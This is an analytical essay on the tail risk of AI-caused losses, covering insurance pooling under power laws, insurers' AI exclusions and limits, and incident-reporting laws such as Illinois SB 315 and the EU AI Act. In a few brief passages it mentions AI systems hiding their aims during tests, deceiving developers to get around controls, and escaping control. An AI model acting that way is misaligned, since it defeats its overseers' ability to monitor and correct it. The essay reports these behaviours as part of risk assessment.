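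Nobody can estimate q, the chance that a serious incident causes extinction, from loss records. If q were 1 in 10,000, 1,700 serious incidents would pass without an extinction 84 per cent of the time. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so any record that people can read contains none, whatever the value of q. With eight billion people alive, a q of 1 in 10,000 adds 800,000 expected deaths per incident, which could far exceed the expected deaths from the rest of the curve. In that case, even someone who knew alpha exactly would know little about the total risk.

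A weakness of this view is that q has to come from judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the missing actuarial basis applies fully here, since two careful people can choose values a thousand times apart and no loss data can show which is closer. The tail view is open to question because it assumes that the largest harms follow the same curve as the small ones, while the nuclear data, thin as they are, suggest a break. Both views may be partly right if an ordinary failure can grow until it disables the people and systems that would stop it.

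The two views respond to different evidence. A run of AI disasters that each killed thousands of people would raise the estimate of extinction risk under the tail view but might leave q unchanged. Proof that AI systems hide their aims during tests would raise q, even in a year without a large loss.

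## What insurers' limits and exclusions reveal

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a tail, so the cover they will and won't sell is evidence of what they expect. They cannot have learned much about the tail of AI losses from claims, since Allianz found that AI claims were too small to put AI among the 20 largest causes of loss. Insurers have started to restrict cover anyway, possibly because they expect the tail to be too fat to insure.

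### Why pooling fails when alpha is below 1

Insurance depends on pooling. If 100 firms with independent losses split every loss equally, each firm pays close to the average, which is easier to plan for than a rare disaster. The table shows how much money each firm would need so that its share exceeds that amount only 1 time in 10,000. The exponential distribution has a mean of $3 million, and the power laws have a minimum loss of $1 million.

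| Distribution of each loss | One firm alone | Each of 100 firms that pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | $28 million | $4 million |
| Power law, alpha 1.5 | $464 million | $103 million |
| Power law, alpha 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Power law, alpha 0.74 | $254 billion | $1.3 trillion |

When the tail exponent, alpha, is 1, pooling risks does not reduce the amount of money each firm needs. At 0.74, the exponent that Henderson and colleagues estimated for victims of cyber events, each firm in the pool needs five times as much money as it would alone.

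The case of two firms that split their losses equally shows why. Each firm usually pays more than a large amount x only when one of the two losses exceeds about 2x. A loss above 2x is 2^alpha times less likely than a loss above x, but with two firms there are two chances of such a loss. If alpha is 1, the two effects cancel. If alpha is below 1, 2^alpha is less than 2, so large payments become more likely. For example, if alpha is 0.5 and a firm on its own has a 10 per cent chance of losing more than $100 million, a firm in the pair has about a 14 per cent chance of paying more than that.

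Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that pooling raises the chance of exceeding every threshold above the minimum loss, however small. For two firms, an alpha of 1 and a minimum loss of 1, the proof is short:

1. Each loss is at least 1, so the average of the two is at least x whenever either loss reaches 2x − 1.
2. The chance that at least one of them does is 2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)².
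3. For every x above 1, this is larger than 1/x, the chance that a single loss reaches x.

This result extends to smaller values of alpha. A loss with an alpha of 0.5 is the square of a loss with an alpha of 1, and the average of two squares is never less than the square of the average. Squaring the losses therefore makes pooling even worse compared with bearing a single loss. The same argument works for any alpha below 1, and the full proof covers any number of firms and unequal shares.

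Pooling cannot make every threshold easier to exceed when the mean loss is finite, because a firm's expected payment in the pool then equals its expected loss alone. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, shows that pooling raises the chance of exceeding very small amounts for any distribution. The increase extends to amounts of every size only for some infinite-mean losses.

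Insurers can avoid the problem by capping what they pay. With an alpha of 0.74 and a limit of $50 million on each loss, the average payout is $7.8 million, and 100 pooled firms would need about $13 million each, compared with $1.3 trillion without the limit. The victims or the firms bear whatever exceeds the limit. Chen and colleagues find in their paper on risk exchange that pooling can still be harmful if the cap on losses is very high.

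### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is "silent", which means existing policies neither mention nor exclude AI. The broker Aon puts over 90 per cent of insured AI risk in this category, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and that American regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms.

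The number of insurers that can use an exclusion overstates how widely customers have lost cover. American International Group (AIG) and Chubb can use the Verisk forms, but AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. The wording of the exclusions also fits poorly with a fear of large losses, because the Verisk definition covers any system that learns from data and can create content, whether it drafts emails or moves money. An insurer worried only about extreme losses could keep covering small errors and cap payouts for large ones.

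A few companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues say that limits of this size are a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest business users will need. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists. Insurers that specialise in AI put the developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

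Some people in the industry have therefore called for a backstop, in which the American government would pay losses above a certain level. Trout and colleagues suggest a model based on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear companies cover about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. For AI, Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion, such as an outage like CrowdStrike's. They consider larger catastrophes, such as an AI-enabled biological attack, nearly impossible to insure privately.

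The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb for how much private insurers can pay, and losses in the low tens of billions would already strain them. It provides little information about alpha. If every AI catastrophe cost almost exactly $60 billion, the tail would be extremely thin, but private insurers still could not cover the losses.

Most of the people who describe the gap in cover stand to gain from a particular remedy. Testudo and Trout's employer both sell AI insurance, so warnings about uninsured losses help them find customers. The broker Marsh, which is paid to arrange cover for businesses, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Developers would benefit from a backstop because taxpayers would bear part of their largest losses. OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to reassure investors about liabilities.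 Established insurers can use talk of uninsurable risks to justify exclusions or higher prices. The claims may still be true, but these interests are a reason to give more weight to the terms of actual policies than to interviews.

### Whether fat tails explain the limits

In theory, fat tails can stop insurers from offering cover. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2008), in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, model insurers with limited liability, whose owners can lose no more than they invested. When losses are heavy-tailed, these insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or share the risk through reinsurance (insurance for insurers), even though the market as a whole has enough money to do so. A central agency could then help by coordinating them.

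Chen and colleagues reach a related result on risk exchange. Firms that each hold an infinite-mean loss will at most swap whole losses rather than share them. Passing the losses to outsiders with a greater tolerance for risk can still leave everyone better off. This supports a government backstop in principle, provided that alpha is below 1.

In two older markets, insurers' decisions have tracked alpha only loosely. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an alpha of 0.5 to 0.6 for the cost of nuclear accidents, yet private insurers have covered the first layer of nuclear liability for decades. Clauset and Woodard estimated an alpha of 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, which implies a finite mean. Insurers nevertheless excluded terrorism widely after September 2001, and the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded airliners until governments stepped in. Alpha could be lower for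 dollar losses than for deaths, but insurers also had a simpler motive, since they had just paid for a risk they had not priced.

Other explanations for the restrictions on AI cover do not need a fat tail at all.

Correlated claims can cause an insurer large losses even when each customer's own losses are thin-tailed. If 100 customers with $50 million limits all rely on one AI model, a single defect could cost their insurer $5 billion. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) shows that a catastrophe market can fail simply because insurers have to pay many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that provide the underlying models, which addresses the correlation between customers' losses.

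According to Chen and Wang, stronger dependence between losses makes the tail of the pooled total larger when the mean is finite but smaller when it is infinite. If two firms with an alpha of 0.5 have independent losses, pooling increases their risk from 10 to 14 per cent, but if they always lose the same amount, the risk stays at 10 per cent because each firm pays what it would have paid alone. An insurer that worries about shared causes is therefore acting as if each customer's losses had a finite mean. This is little evidence about the losses before the policy limit applies, because the limit makes the mean payout finite anyway.

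Insurers usually start with low limits on a new product and raise them as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI, because systems change faster than claims records build up. Insurers often price AI policies by simulating how likely a model is to make errors, according to the Journal. These simulations measure how often errors occur, so insurers have to rely on limits to cap losses of unknown severity. Low limits could therefore reflect ignorance of the tail or a belief that it is fat.

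American law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect AI companies, because their systems contribute to the content. Insurers can't estimate an average loss until courts decide who pays.

**Adverse selection** can shrink an insurance market even if every loss is thin-tailed. Suppose half of an insurer's customers run AI carefully and lose $20,000 a year on average, and the other half lose $100,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge at least $60,000. The careful customers then leave, and the price rises to $100,000. AI systems can differ this way even when their abilities are similar. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability, the results varied widely, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of the variation to safeguards.

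Insurers' limits may partly reflect regulation and habit. Capital rules typically require an insurer to survive the kind of loss expected once in 200 years. Nobody can calculate that loss for AI, but a policy limit caps it. The $50 million figure may also be conventional. According to *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2019), insurers typically buy reinsurance for damage between $50 million and $200 million, so $50 million is roughly what they are used to bearing themselves. Even for hurricanes and earthquakes, which have long records, most insurers buy little reinsurance against the largest events. *The market for catastrophe risk* compares eight explanations for this and finds restrictions on the supply of capital the most convincing.

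*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for the most advanced AI, argues that insurers exclude catastrophic risks or set low limits on them to reduce the variance of their losses. A fat tail raises that variance, but so do correlated losses and having only a few very large customers.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies a different pattern in who gets high limits and when the limits change.

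| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Fat tails | Limits stay low even for audited firms with clear legal duties and no shared suppliers, and even after years of claims |
| Correlation | Firms that run an uncommon model get higher limits than similar firms that use one of the three big providers |
| Missing data | Limits rise steadily as claims and test results accumulate |
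| Unclear liability | Limits are higher for a firm's own losses than for lawsuits against it, and jump after major rulings |
| Adverse selection | Firms that pass outside audits get much higher limits than those that refuse them |
| Regulation and habit | Limits match those on other new products and move with capital rules or reinsurance terms |

The comparison in the second row would be the most useful, because correlation is the strongest alternative explanation to fat tails and the two call for different remedies. If limits were higher for firms with unusual models, a more varied supply of AI models would make more risks insurable. If limits were just as low for those firms, variety would not help much. The published figures don't allow this comparison because they are maximum limits for whole products.

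Prices could reveal more than limits. Large firms often buy insurance in layers. One insurer might cover losses between $10 million and $100 million, and another losses between $100 million and $1 billion. Under a power law, the expected payout per dollar of cover falls by a factor of 10^alpha from the first layer to the second, or about 5.5 for an alpha of 0.74 and 32 for an alpha of 1.5. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of $3 million, the second layer would almost never pay anything. Prices for successive layers of AI cover would therefore show roughly what alpha insurers assume, although they also charge for capital and uncertainty, which would make the tail look fatter than they think it is.

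Trout and colleagues discuss catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could in principle put a price on the highest layers of AI risk, but investors would know far less about that risk than the AI companies do. For now, private insurance for AI stops well below the losses at which the shape of the tail matters most.

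## Data that would separate thin tails from fat tails

Insurers' terms show what insurers expect. A record of actual losses would be better evidence, but only if it were designed from the start for fitting a distribution.

### What a usable record would hold

Each entry needs the loss in dollars and, separately, the number of deaths and serious injuries, because the tail exponent can differ between units. It also needs a label for the event that the loss belongs to, which is hard to assign. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm ended. Editors could count the scandal as one event or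 as one event per family.

If one event includes all the losses that a single correction would have prevented, the scandal is one event. Other analysts may prefer another rule, so the record should list each victim's loss separately to let them regroup the losses. They should still choose a rule before seeing the data, because the choice can determine whether a case such as Anthropic's settlement with authors is strong evidence against a thin tail or no evidence at all.

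The reporting threshold has to be low enough to include ordinary losses. With an alpha of 1, a threshold of $1 million yields 1,000 times as many events as one of $1 billion. Firms also have to report nearly everything above the threshold, because selective reporting distorts the estimate of alpha. Analysts can check how complete the reports are by comparing independent sources. If one source lists 200 losses of a certain size, another lists 100, and 50 appear in both, the true number is about 200 × 100/50, or 400. Repeating the calculation for each size range shows how the chance of being recorded changes with size. As an example of good coverage, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the American aviation regulator. One central system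 supplied most of the reports, and at least ten others contributed.

A measure of exposure, such as the number of transactions an agent handles or the money it can move, would let analysts separate growth in AI use from growth in the severity of harm. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track customers' usage. Analysts would also need to re-estimate each loss at fixed intervals, because lawsuits can take years to settle.

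### How far one event moves belief

Suppose AI losses average $10 million and a record of 1,000 losses includes one above $1 billion. The table shows how likely this would be under three distributions with that mean.

| Distribution | Chance that one loss exceeds $1 billion | Chance of at least one in 1,000 losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44 | about 4 in 10^41 |
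| Lognormal with σ = 2 | 1 in 2,100 | 38% |
| Power law with alpha 1.5 | 1 in 5,200 | 18% |

The event practically rules out an exponential distribution, even one with a higher mean. The mean would have to be about $145 million for a record of 1,000 losses to contain one such event on average, and the other 999 losses are much too small for that. The event barely distinguishes the lognormal from the power law, though here it slightly favours the lognormal.

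Errors in the data considerably weaken the evidence that a very large recorded loss gives for the lognormal. If 1 loss in 100,000 is wrongly recorded as $1 billion or more, a record of 1,000 losses has a 1 per cent chance of containing such an entry even if losses follow the exponential. The entry is then about 39 times as likely under the lognormal as under the exponential, instead of roughly 10^40 times. Someone who had been 99.9 per cent sure of the exponential should still think the exponential more likely than not until the amount is verified.

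The absence of such an event is much weaker evidence. A record of 1,000 losses without a billion-dollar event is only 1.6 times as likely under the exponential as under the lognormal, and 1.2 times as likely as under the power law. The absence alone would favour the exponential by a factor of 20 over the lognormal only after about 6,300 losses, and over the power law only after about 15,600.

### Checks for a few dozen losses

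Some checks are useful with far fewer losses. The next table applies them to the three distributions used earlier, which have a mean of $3 million.

| Check | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law, alpha 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the largest of 50 losses exceeds a fifth of the total | 1 in 1,100 | about 45% | about 27% |
| Average excess over a threshold of $1 million | $3 million | $4.6 million | $2 million |
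| Average excess over a threshold of $10 million | $3 million | $13.5 million | $20 million |
| Median new record if the old one is $20 million | $22 million | $30 million | $32 million |

The easiest check is the largest loss's share of the total, which does not depend on the currency or the average loss. If the largest of 50 losses accounts for more than a fifth of the total, an exponential distribution is very unlikely. The lognormal passes this check more often than the power law does, so the check can only reject thin tails.

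The second and third rows are points on a mean-excess plot. The plot rises steeply for both heavy-tailed distributions, but only two or three of 50 losses would exceed $10 million, so one loss can determine the slope. In the earlier example of estimating alpha, which used losses of $1.2, $1.5, $2, $4 and $20 million, the average excess rises from $4.7 million at a threshold of $1 million to $10 million at a threshold of $2 million. Without the largest loss, the averages are $1.2 million and $2 million, and the second comes from a single loss. Analysts should therefore ignore the right-hand end of the plot, where only a handful of losses remain.

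The size of the jump from one record loss to the next depends on the tail. Under a power law, the median new record is 2^(1/alpha) times the old one, or 1.6 times at an alpha of 1.5 and 2.6 times at 0.74. Estimating alpha from these jumps requires only the largest losses, which are the ones most likely to be publicly reported, but the estimate is rough because 50 losses produce only about three or four jumps. If losses are independent and their distribution does not change, the expected number of records among n losses is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 4.5 for 50 losses, whether the tail is thin or fat. A much higher number suggests that losses are growing over time or that reporting has changed.

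### What the new reporting laws would record

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, or soon will.

| Rule | Smallest incident covered | Who receives reports | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | One death or serious injury; "serious" property damage, with no amount given | National authorities, then the Commission | Probably December 2027 in practice |
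| EU AI Act, Article 55: the most powerful general-purpose models | Any serious incident | The EU's AI Office | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models |
| California, SB 53 | Similar to Illinois | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to Illinois | State regulators | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | One injury if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control; otherwise, more than 50 people or $1 billion | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027 |

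The state laws apply to frontier models, the largest AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
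- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or escape from control
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

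Ordinary losses therefore almost never enter the record. The Air Canada refund, Wolf River's lost sales and the Arup fraud all fall far below the threshold. The Hugging Face intrusion would not count as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt, but it might qualify as deception.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law largely follows those of California and New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three "substantially harmonized". Combining records from the three laws would mostly list the same events three times.

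If AI caused 10,000 losses above $1 million a year, a power law with an alpha of 1.5 would produce a loss above $1 billion about every three years, and the lognormal would produce one about every 32 years. An empty register of such losses would be consistent with either distribution, or with an exponential. Estimating alpha requires only tail events, so the register could in principle provide an estimate, but collecting 50 events would take about 160 years at the power law's rate. Without ordinary losses, nobody could check whether the extremes follow the same curve as the rest. The register would mainly help with the single-event test.

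Illinois will collect too little data even for that purpose. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The law does not require an estimate of the loss, and updating a report is optional. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting by January 2029.

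The EU rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, comes closer to producing a usable record. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, and then investigate it. They can file an incomplete report first and complete it later. The definition of a serious incident also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law (European Commission, 2025, draft guidelines). Because a single death must be reported, the record could show how many events kill one person, ten or a hundred, provided that authorities count the deaths in each event.

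But the record would have gaps. Makers of AI medical devices report only fundamental-rights breaches under Article 73, so deaths from their devices would appear in other registers. Article 73 doesn't require authorities to publish the reports or providers to state a monetary loss. An amendment also postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little effect before then.

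Freshfields notes that the duty for general-purpose models is separate and applies only to those that pose systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. This register would include failures at the largest providers, where losses could accumulate across many customers, but a provider may not know how much its customers lost.

Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, like NASA's for aviation. Wei and Heim explain that the two might have to be separate because fear of fines discourages people from sharing what went wrong. In Illinois, the attorney general both receives incident reports and sues companies that break the law. Combining a mandatory record of large losses with a voluntary record of small ones would overrepresent large losses, which lowers the estimate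 of alpha. A random sample of firms that report every AI loss, however small, would let analysts correct for this.

### Scenarios, simulations and pooled claims

Experts can estimate losses from events that have not happened, as American insurers already do for terrorism. In one exercise, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same for AI. One group writes a detailed scenario, such as an attacker who uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars. Underwriters then estimate its probability and cost, and the two groups repeat the process with new scenarios. Keeping the groups separate lets the underwriters be sceptical of dramatic stories.

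Adding up the yearly probabilities of all scenarios at or above each size turns the scenarios into a curve. Suppose underwriters give a $1 billion scenario a yearly probability of 1 in 10, a $10 billion one 1 in 50, and a $100 billion one 1 in 200. The chance of a loss at least that large then falls fivefold at each step, which is a power law with an alpha of 0.7. If they rate the largest scenario at 1 in 2,000 instead, the chance falls 41-fold at the last step and the tail looks much thinner, so one judgement about an event nobody has seen determines the shape. The choice of scenarios also matters, because writing five $100 billion scenarios and one $1 billion scenario would fatten the tail. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that scenario writers may favour overly dramatic or overly mild events.

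Their mathematics also tends to assume thin tails, even beyond the simplest case of exponential losses. The general model requires a finite mean and derives its averages from a moment-generating function, the average of e^(sZ) over all possible losses Z. This average is infinite for every positive s if losses follow a lognormal or a power law. Read strictly, the model excludes both, although Carpenter and colleagues say it can handle distributions with massive extremes. Scenarios are most useful for finding out how a large loss could happen and what would stop it.

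Trout and colleagues suggest using performance test results in place of claims data when setting prices. A simulation of a whole company could also measure the rate at which damage grows and the rate at which staff notice it. In the stopped-growth model, alpha is the second rate divided by the first. The simulated losses are less informative because the test environment limits their size. An agent with access to 100 fake customer accounts cannot damage more than 100. Staff who know a test is under way may also respond faster than usual.

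Insurance claims record actual dollar amounts, and insurers have pooled them before. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used shared medical malpractice claims to develop safer practices. Policy limits hide the size of the largest losses, but the number of claims that reach the limit helps distinguish the distributions. Of 500 losses above $1 million under a $50 million limit, about 28 would reach it with an alpha of 0.74, one or two with an alpha of 1.5, four under the lognormal and practically none under the exponential. These counts would not show whether the same curve holds above $50 million. If insurers also exclude failures at model providers, as Trout and colleagues recommend, the pooled claims would omit the events most likely to affect thousands of firms at once.

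### Whether a record can keep up with the models

Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and argue that loss data will therefore go out of date quickly. Analysts could give recent losses more weight, but if the weight of a loss halves every four months, even a very long record provides only about as much information as 11.5 months of equally weighted data. With 50 tail events a year, that is 48 events, and the 95 per cent range for an alpha of 1 would stay at about 0.72 to 1.28. Narrowing that range to within 0.1 of alpha would take about 400 tail events a year.

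The tail exponent may change more slowly than AI models do. Maillart and Sornette found that the distribution of identity theft sizes stayed stable for years, and Wheatley and colleagues found that alpha for data breaches fell over eight years. If a record of AI losses became half as informative every two years instead of every four months, the same 50 tail events a year would eventually narrow the range for alpha to about 0.88 to 1.12.

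The factors that determine the size of a loss change at different speeds. Within weeks, a new model can change how fast damage spreads, whereas firm sizes and court awards change over years. If each entry includes the model version, the duration of the failure, the size of the firm and the AI system's permissions, analysts can re-estimate the fast-changing factors from recent incidents, including small ones, and keep the older data for the rest. They would still have no data on a new kind of failure until it happened.
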